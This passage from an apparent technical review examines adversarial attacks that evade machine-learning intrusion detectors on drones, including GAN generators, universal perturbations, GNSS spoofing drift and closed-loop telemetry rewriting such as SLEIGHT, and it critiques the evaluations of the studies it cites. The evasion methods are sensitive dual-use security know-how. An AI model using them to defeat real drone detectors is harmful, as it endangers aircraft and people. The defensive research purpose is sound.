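| XGBoost | 90.8% | 68.8% | 68.0% | 86.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 92.7% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 90.4% |
| Deeper neural network | 72.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 67.9% |

The four tree models lost about 23 points under MI-FGSM, more than either neural network, even though the surrogate was a neural network. At an *ε* of 0.01, CatBoost lost only 0.3 points. Accumulating gradients, which image researchers use to improve transfer, made almost no difference compared with PGD. DIM's random transformations made the attack much weaker. On aircraft data, by contrast, the attack that accumulated gradients transferred far better than BIM, but it also averaged them over time, so either change may explain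 the improvement.

### A defence that has seen the attack

Combining detectors was not enough to stop transferred attacks. When Alatawi let the strongest models vote, the average attack success rate was still between 52% and 60%, and PGD succeeded 98% of the time. Alatawi then retrained the individual models on adversarial samples labelled as a third class, which reduced the average to 25%. An ensemble of LightGBM models trained the same way reduced it to 3%. The average for the undefended models was 56%, or 41% according to the abstract.

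Alatawi did not test the defence against an attacker who knew of it. The 820,903 adversarial samples used for training came from the same eight attacks on the same undefended network as the test samples. The ensemble may therefore have learned to recognise traces of those attacks without getting better at recognising the underlying intrusions. These traces are distinctive, since a second classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which attack had produced a sample. Even under these favourable conditions, 27% of the ZOO samples passed as normal.

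Luo and colleagues tested adversarial training in a similar way, adding 20 of their altered flights to the training data and testing on the other 20. Accuracy against TNAI-FGSM rose from 51–53% to 75–78%. They acknowledge that an attacker can adapt and that adversarial training does not solve this.

An informed attacker would train a surrogate with the same defence and look for intrusions that the surrogate labels normal. Using tree models does not prevent this, because HopSkipJump and the tree-specific attacks work without gradients. On images, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that defended models of the same family remain sensitive in the same places, so perturbations computed on one can carry over to the others. The corresponding test of Alatawi's ensemble would use as its surrogate a second ensemble trained on separate traffic and its own adversarial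 samples.

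## Attacks produced by a trained generator or a universal perturbation

The attacks described so far require new gradients or queries for each malicious sample. An attacker can instead do most of the computation in advance, either by training a neural network to output perturbations (a generator) or by computing a single universal perturbation to add to every sample. Panda and Guo tested a generator on the Tello recordings. The evidence for universal perturbations against intrusion detectors comes from ordinary network traffic.

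### Paying for the attack in advance

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) described an early attack generator called AdvGAN. The generator takes a sample *x* and outputs a perturbation *G(x)*. Training adjusts it until the target model misclassifies *x + G(x)*. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell altered samples from real ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that look natural. Two networks trained against each other form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

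Once trained, AdvGAN altered 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. AdvGAN's time excludes training, which can be long. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) trained generators for up to 200 passes through the data to attack time-series classifiers, and compared them with a ten-step version of FGSM. Training for 200 passes on 10,000 samples runs the target model as many times as ten-step attacks on 200,000 samples, or about 28 hours of drone flight at two samples a second.

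A trained generator's speed probably matters little to someone attacking a drone, because computing a small detector's gradient takes far less time than the half second between readings. The greater benefit is that the attacker no longer needs the detector once training ends. However, the generated attacks are somewhat weaker. Even with the best generator design for each case, the single-pass generator of Baronov and colleagues fooled the target less often than the ten-step attack in six of nine tests. In one of those six, the generator succeeded 46% of the time and the ten-step attack 89%.

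### A generator trained on drone data

Panda and Guo used 12,514 samples from Hassler and colleagues' recordings, with 30 features scaled from 0 to 1, and held out a fifth of the samples for testing. Their detector is a feedforward network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. It sorts samples into benign flight and several known types of attack, and classified every test sample correctly.

That perfect score is suspicious because the features include the timestamp and frame number, which Hassler and colleagues deliberately deleted. Panda and Guo also do not say whether they kept whole flights together when splitting the data. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise recording sessions as well as intrusions. However, the perfect score makes evasion easier to measure. If the detector catches every malicious sample before the attack, the attack's success rate is the same whether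 one divides by all malicious samples or only by those caught.

The attack uses a conditional GAN, in which the generator receives a label as well as random noise. Here the label is the type of attack. The generator has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and outputs a change for each of the 30 features. Unlike AdvGAN's generator, it does not receive the sample it has to disguise.

For an altered sample *x′*, the generator's loss has three terms:

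L = 1 · KL( f(x′), benign ) + 10 · ‖x′ − x(benign)‖² − 0.1 · log D(x′)

The first term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the detector's output probabilities *f(x′)* are from a confident "benign". As printed, the term divides by zero if the benign label gives the attack types no probability. The code probably used the two distributions in the reverse order, which reduces the term to the negative logarithm of the benign probability. The second term is the squared distance from benign data. In the third, *D(x′)* is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the sample being genuinely benign.

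Suppose the detector gives an altered sample a 50% chance of being benign, its squared distance from the benign data is 0.2, and the discriminator gives it 40%. The three terms are then 0.69, 2.0 and 0.09, so the distance term dominates. Reducing that term makes the sample more like normal flight, which can also undo the intrusion, as in attacks on autoencoders.

A trained generator then changes each malicious sample in several steps:

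x⁽ⁱ⁾ = Clip { x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + G(z⁽ⁱ⁾, c) }

Here *z⁽ⁱ⁾* is fresh noise, *c* is the attack type, and the clip function keeps every feature within *ε* of its original value. Panda and Guo compare this refinement to projected gradient descent (PGD). However, PGD recalculates its direction at every step, whereas this generator does not take the current sample as input. If its outputs for a feature usually have the same sign, that feature drifts to the *ε* limit and stays there. After enough steps, all samples of one attack type may have been changed in nearly the same way.

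Panda and Guo also wanted the altered samples to resemble natural outliers, data that are unusual but not designed to fool anyone. They had no recordings of unusual flights, so they made outliers by adding random noise to malicious samples. They call an attack stealthy if its samples are about as far from benign data as these outliers are, but fool the detector much more often. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. In practice, they compared how far the altered samples and the outliers had each moved from the original attacks. The two distances were closest between 25 and 40 refinement steps, and success rose sharply after 30, so they chose 35.

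With 35 steps, the attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time at a maximum change of 0.03 and nearly 100% at 0.04. Random noise seldom fooled the detector. In the earlier height example, 0.04 of the range was 2 metres, or half a standard deviation.

The budget is uncertain because the paper describes it in two ways. The algorithm clips the total change, but a formula adds up the clipped changes from every step. At a budget of 0.04, that sum could reach 1.44, more than a feature's entire range. Panda and Guo also did not run FGSM or PGD at the same budgets, so their results do not show whether the generator was better than a standard gradient attack.

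They also list no features that the attacker must leave unchanged. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) treat their unconstrained feature changes as evidence of a weakness in the model, without assuming that real traffic could carry them. The same caution applies here, particularly to changes to timestamps and frame numbers.

### The access that training requires

Panda and Guo assume that the attacker reaches the detector through an external interface, which suggests a query-based attack. Their loss contains the detector's output, however, and ordinary training needs the derivative of that output. For the first term of the loss, the chain rule gives

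∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂f) · (∂f/∂x′) · (∂x′/∂θ)

where *θ* are the generator's parameters. The middle factor is the detector's gradient with respect to its input, the same quantity that FGSM uses. An interface that returns only probabilities does not supply it.

The attacker could estimate the gradient by finite differences, which would take 60 queries per sample for 30 features, or 3,840 for a training batch of 64. Panda and Guo do not describe such an estimate or a substitute model, and write only that the GAN can be trained in a standard manner. They most likely backpropagated through their own detector, which would make the training white-box.

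Baronov and colleagues state this requirement for their main generator, although they too introduce the problem as black-box. Xiao and colleagues use the term "semi-whitebox" for an attacker who needs access to the model only while training the generator. That term fits the drone attack best. It would suit an attacker who extracts the detector from one aircraft, trains a generator on it, and then attacks other aircraft that carry the same detector.

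Other generators work without the target's gradients. In *IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018), the discriminator learns to reproduce the detector's labels, so the generator can use the discriminator's gradients instead. On NSL-KDD, a general network dataset, detection rates fell close to zero for several kinds of detector. Panda and Guo's discriminator cannot replace the detector in this way because it learns to predict whether a sample is really benign, regardless of the detector's label.

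A substitute model also has to be trained on the right samples. Xiao and colleagues first trained one on the target's predictions for ordinary images, and only 10.3% of the attacks built with it succeeded against one photo classifier. When they kept querying the target with the generator's latest outputs and retrained the substitute on the results, success rose to 78.5%. An attacker with only a fixed set of recorded predictions would therefore succeed much less often than one who can query the detector throughout training.

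### The defence and its missing attacker

Panda and Guo also proposed a way to catch their own attack. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder on benign and malicious samples with their labels. Its encoder *q* turns a sample into a distribution over compressed codes *z*, and its decoder estimates how probable the sample is given a code and a label *c*. Averaging over *k* codes drawn from the encoder gives a score, the negative log-likelihood:

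NLL(x) = −log [ (1/k) Σ p(x, zᵢ | c) / q(zᵢ | x, c) ]

A high score means that the sample is improbable under the model. The score separated the adversarial samples from the outliers with an area under the curve (AUC) of nearly 0.99, which means that, given one random sample of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 99% of the time. Two other measures did worse, including the Mahalanobis distance, which is a sample's distance from a class average relative to the spread of the data.

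Panda and Guo measured the AUC on two groups of malicious samples, one with a calculated perturbation added and the other with random noise, so it doesn't show how often the defence would raise an alarm during normal flight. The difference in size between the perturbation and the noise could also explain much of the separation. The weakest noise they tested had a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, which moves a 30-feature sample by about 0.55 in the L2 norm, while a perturbation clipped at 0.04 per feature can move it by at most 0.22.

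The attacker in this test did not adapt to the defence, because none of the three terms in the generator's loss involves the autoencoder's score. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could add its score as a fourth term and train the generator to evade both models, since the autoencoder is also a neural network with usable gradients. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) has the same limitation, but states outright that its attacker is unaware of the new detectors.

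### One change for many inputs

A universal perturbation *v* is a fixed change that works on most inputs. Against an intrusion detector, the attacker wants

‖v‖ ≤ ε  and  P( the detector accepts x + v ) ≥ r

where *x* is a random malicious sample and *r* the desired success rate.

For a linear detector, FGSM produces a universal perturbation because the gradient is the same for every input. On the toy detector, the step (−0.6, +0.6, −0.6) lowers every score by 1.5. Malicious samples that scored below 1.5 then evade detection, but one that scored 2.0 still raises the alarm.

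A neural network's gradient varies from sample to sample, so the attacker has to search for a single perturbation that works on many samples. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) went through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, they computed the smallest extra change that would fool the network, added it to the perturbation, and scaled the result back to the size limit. The perturbations, each computed from 10,000 images for one of six networks, fooled that network on 78% to 94% of new images and the other networks on 39% to 74%.

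*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied universal perturbations to an intrusion detector trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Here each action is a label, and the reward depends on whether the label is correct. The training gave future rewards almost no weight, so the detector is close to an ordinary neural classifier. It was 99.78% accurate on CICIDS2018, a general network traffic dataset with 76 features.

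The attacker could freely change only five features: the number of packets in each direction, their total size in each direction, and the duration of the connection. Eight others, such as packets per second, had to be recalculated from these, and the remaining 63 stayed fixed. With a maximum change of 0.03, the best universal perturbation raised the false-negative rate (the share of malicious samples accepted as benign) to about 90%. FGSM and BIM levelled off at around 40%.

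That ranking reflects how FGSM and BIM were implemented more than the strength of universal perturbations. An attack that can choose a different change for each sample could also choose the shared one, so the best such attack cannot do worse under the same limits. One possible cause of the weaker FGSM and BIM results is that the gradient steps did not account for how the eight recalculated features would change.

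The same group's follow-up, *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, keeps these feature rules and the white-box attacker. It searches for a perturbation that moves samples well past the decision boundary, so that it also works on nearby samples. On the toy detector, a change that lowers a sample's score from 1.4 to −0.6 leaves it 0.39 past the boundary, so the same change would let every malicious sample within 0.39 of the original evade detection.

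To find such a perturbation, the attack goes through 600 network connections, again skipping any that the detector already misclassifies under the current perturbation. For each of the others, it runs PGD from ten starting points and keeps the result that lies farthest beyond the decision boundary. It then uses the gradient of that distance to update the shared perturbation. A second version shifts more of the perturbation budget to the features that most influence the detector's decision.

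With the first version, the false-negative rate rose from about 20% at an L2 budget of 0.04 to 72% at 0.09. Above 0.13, the detector's F1 score was below 0.3, which implies a false-negative rate above about 82% if false alarms stayed rare. The second version raised the false-negative rate by roughly ten more percentage points at the smallest budgets. False-negative rates were about 78% on UNSW-NB15 and 43% on NSL-KDD, two other network datasets, although the NSL-KDD test allowed budgets up to three times as large.

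The researchers also tested transfer between four detectors, which covered three reinforcement-learning methods and two network sizes. They computed a perturbation on each detector at a budget of 0.15 and applied it to the others. They call the transfer "strong" in the main text and the attack's performance "decent" in the appendix. All four detectors are neural networks trained on CICIDS2018, so the test doesn't cover tree-based detectors or surrogates trained on different data.

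None of this traffic came from drones. In the closest drone-related test, *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) used universal perturbations against external radio receivers that detect drones, rather than against a drone's own intrusion detector.

A universal perturbation might suit telemetry better than separate changes to each sample. Adding 2 metres to every height reading causes one jump at the start but leaves the later differences between readings unchanged. Changes computed separately can vary from one reading to the next, which could make the drone appear to jitter, and a detector that looks at sequences could notice this.

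## From altered features to a drone in flight

Nearly all the attacks described so far edit rows in a recorded dataset. Someone attacking a drone has to change what the aircraft transmits or senses instead, so that the detector's own software produces the row they want.

Apruzzese and colleagues, in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, call editing a row of features a feature-space attack and changing the underlying data a problem-space attack. On an office network, a feature-space attack raises the number in the "duration" column, while a problem-space attack makes malware pause so that its connections last longer. Of the 23 entries dated 2019 or earlier in their survey of published attacks, 20 edited features.

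### Which features an attacker can change

Protocols restrict some feature values. A Wi-Fi frame's sequence number, one of the cyber features in the Tello recordings, is a whole number from 0 to 4,095 that normally rises by one from frame to frame. If the recorded numbers are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is about 1,180, so a perturbation of 0.5 on the standardised scale changes the number by about 590. An attacker can make that change in a dataset, but a frame transmitted with it would be far out of order.

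Consecutive readings also have to be physically consistent. The Tello drone produces two readings a second, so shifting its reported position 2 metres east in one reading and 2 metres west in the next would imply an extra speed of 8 metres per second, which would not match its accelerometer data.

A gradual change avoids the contradiction. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, simulated an attack on satellite navigation (GNSS, the general term for GPS and similar systems) that blends the drone's true position *P* with a false one:

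P(spoofed) = (1 − α) · P + α · P(false)

Here *α* rises steadily from 0 to 1. With 50 steps, as in Panda and Guo's test, and a false position 30 metres away, each step adds only 0.6 metres. They assume that the attacker stays close to the drone and imitates the timing, power and direction of the real signals, none of which is necessary when changing a number in a simulation.

The drone's software computes other features from the readings, such as the Kalman-filter residuals. If the filter predicts a height of 10.0 metres and the attacker raises the measurement from 10.2 to 10.6 metres, the residual grows from 0.2 to 0.6 metres. An edited row of feature values can combine a higher measurement with a smaller residual, but no real measurement could produce both if the prediction stayed at 10.0 metres.

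An attacker who can only forge satellite signals or telemetry cannot directly set the motor commands. The commands still change during the attack because the flight controller reacts to the false readings, and a detector that monitors the motors also receives these changes as input.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker's power by access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, feedback from the detector, and whether the attacker changes real traffic or only features. They consider an attack most realistic when the attacker changes real traffic, has partial knowledge of the features, and has no feedback or training data. For drones, their account suggests ordering the constraints as below, from the one that demands the least power to the one that demands the most.

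| Constraint | Drone example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol rules | Wi-Fi sequence number | The message format, which is often public |
| Physical continuity | Position and speed | The drone's current readings |
| Computed features | Kalman-filter residual | Some knowledge of the features and the estimator |
| No access to the source | Motor commands | Control of the flight controller or of the detector's input |

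Computed features may be less of an obstacle on drones than elsewhere because open-source flight software can reveal the estimator's structure, as Panda points out. The last row assumes an attacker who controls the detection system. Such an attacker has more direct options than subtle perturbations, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue.

### Impossible inputs

A test that ignores these constraints can exaggerate the danger. For example, suppose the attacker can alter only the toy detector's first feature, and the third feature is the size of a residual that grows by half a unit for each unit the first falls.

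| What the attack changes | Fall in the score | *ε* needed to evade |
|---|---|---|
| All three features, freely | 2.5*ε* | 0.56 |
| Only the first feature | 1.2*ε* | 1.17 |
| The first feature, with the third reacting | 0.95*ε* | 1.47 |

At a budget of 0.6, an attack would evade the detector in an offline test, but the constrained attacker would need well over twice that budget. Richeson and colleagues' published formulas apply one step to the whole sample, including any Kalman-filter residuals that their feature selection kept. Some of the missed attacks in their results may therefore correspond to readings that no flight could produce.

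Apruzzese and colleagues recommend checking in feature-space tests that related features still agree and that no value is impossible, such as a TCP packet larger than 64 kilobytes. The altered sample must also still do harm without triggering other defences. A drone's software might reject an out-of-order frame or a jump in position before the learned detector processed it. Apruzzese and colleagues worry that the volume of unconstrained results could persuade defenders that every learned detector is unreliable, which Apruzzese and colleagues don't believe.

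### Small errors that add up

Offline tests can also understate the danger, because altering the readings doesn't change the path of a recorded flight. In a live flight, the controller acts on the altered readings, and a bias too small to notice in any one row of data can grow into a large position error.

Suppose a false satellite position moves 4 centimetres further from the truth at each update, five times a second, and the drone's estimator corrects its own position by a fifth of each residual *r*. The residual then changes from one update to the next as

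r(next) = (1 − 0.2) · r + 4 cm

and settles at 4 / 0.2 = 20 centimetres. If the alarm threshold is 50 centimetres, no update sets it off. After 50 seconds, however, the satellite position is wrong by 10 metres and the estimate has followed it almost all the way. The controller keeps the *estimated* position on course, so the real drone ends up nearly 10 metres off course.

A closed-loop test captures this effect because the altered data feed back into the drone's control. The drone's reaction also produces motor commands and accelerations that a recording does not contain, and these may reveal the attack.

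Panda ran such a test in simulation, where a trained navigation policy flew a quadrotor to a goal among moving obstacles. A search program looked for false satellite positions that did the most damage to the mission while rarely failing the estimator's consistency check, which compares each residual with its expected spread. Panda then ran the resulting attacks against recurrent autoencoders that the search had not used. These autoencoders process the estimated flight state as a sequence.

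| Attack | Missions completed | Flights with an alarm from the autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal change in position | 59% | nearly 100% |
| Simple added offset | 45% | 30–40% |
| Optimised attack | 28–29% | 10–15% |

Without an attack, the drone completed about 98% of its missions. The optimised attacks raised the median collision rate from about 2% to 70–72%. The detectors usually missed these most damaging attacks, but a developer who tested only against the sinusoidal attack would conclude that the detectors were almost perfect.

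The alarm rates cover only attacked flights, so some of those alarms may have been ordinary false alarms. The damage depends on the learned navigation policy, which turned small position errors into collisions. A drone following fixed waypoints through open air might only have drifted off course.

### Evading detectors in closed loop

*SLEIGHT*, presented by Asif, Veksler and colleagues at the VehicleSec symposium in August 2026, reports the most complete closed-loop test of learned drone detectors so far. The attacker sits on the link between the autopilot and a separate program that directs the mission, for example on a second computer aboard the drone, and can read and rewrite the telemetry that both the mission program and the detector receive. The altered telemetry leads the mission program to send wrong instructions to the autopilot, which carries them out as given.

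The attacker can alter only some navigation channels, such as GPS position, and cannot alter the motor signals, the controller's variables, the flight software or the detector itself. The attacker has no access to the detector's parameters and never queries it. Except for being on the link, this attacker is close to the one Apruzzese and colleagues consider most realistic.

The attacker uses a private model of normal data as a surrogate for the detector, which makes SLEIGHT a transfer attack. To build the model, the attacker records harmless flights of a comparable drone and trains an autoencoder on them, with a separate threshold for each flight phase (take-off, transit, hover and landing). Unlike most surrogates, this model needs no examples of intrusions. Asif and colleagues used the same attack against every detector they tested.

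A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a change *Δx* to the current readings that should push the drone off course. SLEIGHT then scales the proposal down:

x′ = x + α · (M ⊙ Δx)

*M* contains a 1 for each channel the attacker can alter and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. SLEIGHT chooses the largest *α* between 0 and 1 that meets four conditions:

- The private model still scores the recent readings as normal.
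- No channel changes by more than a fixed budget.
- The change differs only slightly from the one in the previous step.
- Every value is valid for its message.

For example, suppose SLEIGHT changed the last reading by 0.4 metres, the model proposes changing the next by 0.8 metres, and the change may grow by at most 0.3 metres per step. The new change can then be at most 0.7 metres. If the private model would flag anything above 0.6 metres, *α* is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. When no change meets all four conditions, SLEIGHT forwards the true reading and waits.

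These rules address most of the constraints on real attackers. *M* excludes channels the attacker can't reach, the validity rule enforces the protocol's constraints, and the limit on changes between steps keeps the readings physically continuous. SLEIGHT can also alter related channels together, such as GPS and barometric altitude, so that they still agree.

Asif and colleagues tested four detectors in pure simulation and with a real Pixhawk flight controller connected to a simulated aircraft. Two of them, PID-Piper and ConFIDe, compare sensor readings with controller and motor signals, which should make it harder to falsify one channel unnoticed. The attack went undetected more than 96% of the time when it altered only GPS data, more than 95% of the time against ConFIDe, and more than 90% of the time against PID-Piper. It moved a single drone up to about 11 metres from its intended path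 or landing point, and the deviation exceeded 60 metres in swarm tests.

ConFIDe's high no-alarm rate may be partly because it was built to detect a different kind of attack. *ConFIDe* describes a detector that verifies the signals sent to the motors, tested against a hardware Trojan that tampered with them. SLEIGHT doesn't tamper with those signals, so the motors follow the controller's commands exactly and a check for tampering between controller and motor can't detect the attack.

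Asif and colleagues define one no-alarm rate per time step and another per flight, but they present their headline figures without specifying which rate they used. If a detector raised no alarm on 96% of steps and its errors were independent, only about 2% of 100-step flights would pass without an alarm. The headline figures also come without the matching rates for undisturbed flights. The 11-metre deviation is a maximum, and a typical flight may have deviated much less.

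Like any surrogate, the private model becomes less reliable when the target flies under different conditions, such as stronger wind or a different payload. SLEIGHT can use a stricter threshold to allow for this, but that makes the deviation smaller.

The attack assumes that the telemetry link does not use message signing, a cryptographic check that reveals whether anyone has altered a message. Signing is optional in MAVLink 2, the protocol in these tests. With signing on, an attacker on the link would need the key or control of a trusted device. Asif and colleagues argue that many systems remain exposed because signing requires operators to distribute keys to every component. Even with signing, a compromised onboard computer that holds a key could sign false messages, so the detector would still be useful.

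Signing does not protect the sensors themselves. In an abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), Han and Kim report a simulated attack that biases a drone's gyroscope. Common autopilots use the gyroscope for fast attitude control but correct the position estimate with slower GPS updates, so the bias affects the motors before the estimator can detect a contradiction. A learned attack policy steered drones into a target region 10 metres in radius more than 85% of the time. It also evaded an anomaly detector and the autopilot's failsafes, and carried over to real drones. Han and Kim assume the attacker can already inject the bias and observe the drone from outside.

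### Evidence that never reaches the detector

A detector may miss an attack because its model is poor or because its inputs contain no trace of the attack. Better training can help only with the first problem. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) studies a case in which the trace is provably absent.

Drones in a swarm can check one another by comparing their reported positions with radio measurements of the distances between them. Suppose two drones report positions of 0 and 5 metres along a line, and they measure a distance of 5 metres. If an attacker shifts only the second drone's satellite position by 10 metres, the reports imply a distance of 15 metres and the check fails. If the attacker shifts both by 10 metres, the reports become 10 and 15, and still agree with the measurement. In general, for reported positions *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* and a common shift *c*,

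(zᵢ + c) − (zⱼ + c) = zᵢ − zⱼ

Any detector that uses only differences in position and measured distances therefore receives the same input with or without the shift. This holds for hand-written rules and for neural networks of any size. Adversarial training would not help, since there is no altered input to learn from.

Park and Yoo tested this in simulation with a shift that grew slowly. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first two detectors use only relative positions. The other two also use an "anchor", a position measurement independent of satellite navigation, which half of the drones had.

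| Detector | Shift of 2 cm/s | 5 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance check | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Joint check of positions and distances | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Anchor only | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anchor combined with distances | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a second simulation, eight drones running real autopilot software drifted by about 10.1 metres, and none of their built-in alarms went off in any of 20 runs. With anchors on four of the drones, the system could estimate the true positions of the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres.

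Park and Yoo also wrote a monitor that analyses the sequence of residuals in each drone's own estimator. It caught the attack in all 20 runs at every speed from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, with one false alarm in ten undisturbed runs. At half a centimetre per second, it caught only one run in ten, the same as its false alarm rate. This approach can work because, as in the earlier example, a single residual of 20 centimetres is unremarkable, but hundreds in a row in the same direction are suspicious. The onboard data contained traces of the attack that the autopilot's built-in alarms failed to use.

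SLEIGHT's results do not distinguish between the two explanations. The detectors that monitor motors and controllers received some signals the attacker had not altered, so their inputs may have held evidence the models did not use. Running a sequence monitor like Park and Yoo's on the same flights would help show whether that evidence was there.

Shifting every receiver's apparent position by exactly the same amount is also hard. One transmitter can preserve the formation exactly for at most nine receivers, and a larger swarm would need several coordinated transmitters. Park and Yoo used no radio equipment but added errors scaled from an earlier hardware experiment. The distance check still flagged only 7% of attacks, close to its 5% false alarm target, and began to work only when the errors were about 500 times as large.

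Adding a measurement replaces the blind spot with a limit that depends on the measurement's quality. Suppose an anchor's error drifts by up to *γ* per second over a flight of length *T*. To avoid false alarms, the threshold has to be at least *γT*, the largest error that drift alone can cause. An attack at speed *v* that begins at time *t*ₛ and moves in the same direction as the drift partly cancels it, leaving a difference of *v*(*T* − *t*ₛ) − *γT* at the end. The alarm goes off only if this exceeds *γT*, so the slowest detectable attack has a speed of

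v = 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T)

If the attack begins a quarter of the way through the flight, this limit is 2.67*γ*. In simulation, Park and Yoo measured 2.66*γ* plus 1.3 centimetres per second for ordinary measurement noise. If an anchor drifts by 1 centimetre per second, an attack just below that measured limit could move the swarm about 2.4 metres during an 80-second flight.

A detector that analyses the whole sequence can do better, because the start of an attack puts a bend in an otherwise steady drift. But if the attack and the drift begin together and grow in the same way, there is no bend, and the detector cannot distinguish the two from these measurements.

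## What the comparison of attack settings shows

An attacker who has a detector's parameters can still use black-box methods, either by querying a private copy of the detector or by training a surrogate and transferring perturbations from it. The best white-box attack therefore hides at least as many intrusions as the best black-box attack under the same limits. Some published results show the reverse, which points to a problem with the test.

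### The expected order

Let *S* be the share of malicious samples that the best attack in a given setting gets past the detector. Then

S(white-box) ≥ S(query with scores) ≥ S(query with labels only)

S(white-box) ≥ S(transfer)

A detector's score is at least as useful to an attacker as its label, because an attacker who knows the cut-off can work out the label from the score. Query attacks and transfer attacks cannot be ranked this way. Either could do better, since a query attacker may have no flight data for training a surrogate and a transfer attacker has no access to the detector.

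The order applies to the best attack in each setting, which may not be the one a study ran. Suppose FGSM, computed on the detector's own gradients, hides 40 of 100 malicious samples, ZOO hides 45 by querying, and 20 samples are hidden by both. A study that ran only these attacks would report that the black-box attack is stronger. But a white-box attacker could run both and keep whichever change worked, which would hide 65 samples. A fair white-box result therefore counts a sample as evading detection if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

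The detector, malicious samples, perturbation budget, features the attacker can change and measure of success must also be the same in each setting. Luo and colleagues came close to this in their aircraft-position tests, and their results followed the expected order. BIM did less damage when transferred, even with a larger budget.

Hidden gradients can reverse the order. Suppose the developers of the toy detector convert its score *g* into a probability:

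p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20g))

The malicious sample scores 1.4, so *p* is within a trillionth of 1, and single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed loss and its gradient are therefore zero, so FGSM leaves the sample unchanged at any budget. A label-only attack still works because the detector's decision boundary has not moved. The white-box attacker can fix the problem by taking the gradient of *g* instead of *p*. FGSM then evades the detector at any *ε* above 0.56.

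*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats a black-box attack that outperforms white-box attacks as a sign of obfuscated gradients. Other signs are a single-step attack that outperforms an iterated one, an attack that fails on some samples even with no limit on the size of the changes, and a random search that finds evasive changes where gradient attacks find none. Some defences hide gradients on purpose, but a network's design can also hide them unintentionally.

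The results of the transfer test in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* form a four-by-four grid. The diagonal entries are white-box results for the four network detectors, and the rest are transfer results. Each detector should miss the most attacks in the white-box setting. The grid makes exceptions easy to spot, and an exception would mean that the white-box attack on that detector was weaker than it could have been.

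### One drone detector in three settings

*GIIDS-AR* (Kabir, Mowla and colleagues, 2026) tested a single drone detector under black-box, white-box and transfer attacks. *GIIDS* (2025) introduced the original version of this detector, which should work on many types of drone despite differences in their sensor data. It is a stacking ensemble, in which one model learns to combine the outputs of several others. Its AUC ranged from 92% to 100%, depending on how the researchers split the data for training and testing.

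Kabir and colleagues used live and simulated telemetry, and tested the detector on data not used to train it. The black-box attack reduced its accuracy to 72%, and the white-box attack reduced its recall to 49.9%. Their abstract gives no figure for the transfer attack.

A recall of 49.9% looks much worse than an accuracy of 72%, but the two figures may describe similar damage, since accuracy also counts benign samples. If half the samples were malicious and the detector raised false alarms on 1% of the benign ones, a recall of 49.9% would mean an accuracy of

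½ × 49.9% + ½ × 99% = 74.5%

Under those assumptions, the white-box attack did slightly less damage than the black-box attack. This result depends on the class mix, as the table shows with the false alarm rate held constant.

| Malicious share of the test set | Recall implied by 72% accuracy | Accuracy implied by 49.9% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.0% | 84.3% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 74.5% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 64.6% |

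The abstract does not show which attack was stronger, because it gives neither the proportion of malicious samples nor the false alarm rate. The two attacks did equal damage if about 55% of the samples were malicious. They would also have done equal damage on a balanced set if the false alarm rate were 5.9%.

The detector's design could also have weakened the white-box attack. If the ensemble contains decision trees, which have no usable gradients, a black-box attack that doesn't rely on gradients could well do more damage than a standard white-box one.

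Kabir and colleagues then retrained the detector with adversarial examples and reported an accuracy of 99.0%, an F1 score of 99.8% and an AUC of 1.00. The accuracy and F1 score do not fit a single test with two classes. An F1 score of 99.8% means about four errors for every 1,000 intrusions caught, so accuracy would be at least 99.6%. The figures probably come from different attacks or datasets.

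The value of this recovery depends on whether Kabir and colleagues computed new perturbations on the retrained detector, as a white-box attacker would. The abstract doesn't specify this. If they reused perturbations computed on the original detector, the white-box attack became a transfer attack, with the old detector as an outdated surrogate, and part of the improvement would come from the change of setting.

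They also conclude that techniques for generalising across drones contribute to robustness. The detector already used those techniques when its recall dropped to 49.9%, which casts some doubt on that claim. Supporting it would require comparing this detector with one that lacks the techniques, under the same attacks.

### Transfer and query attacks on five drone detectors

Aboelmagd and colleagues compared transfer and query attacks on the same detectors but ran no white-box attack. In their scenario, the operator trains five detectors on the Tello recordings of Richeson and colleagues. The attacker trains a surrogate on the public Tello dataset of Hassler and colleagues, from which Aboelmagd and colleagues kept only one kind of attack, false data injection. Because both datasets come from the Tello, an attacker with recordings of a different aircraft would probably do worse.

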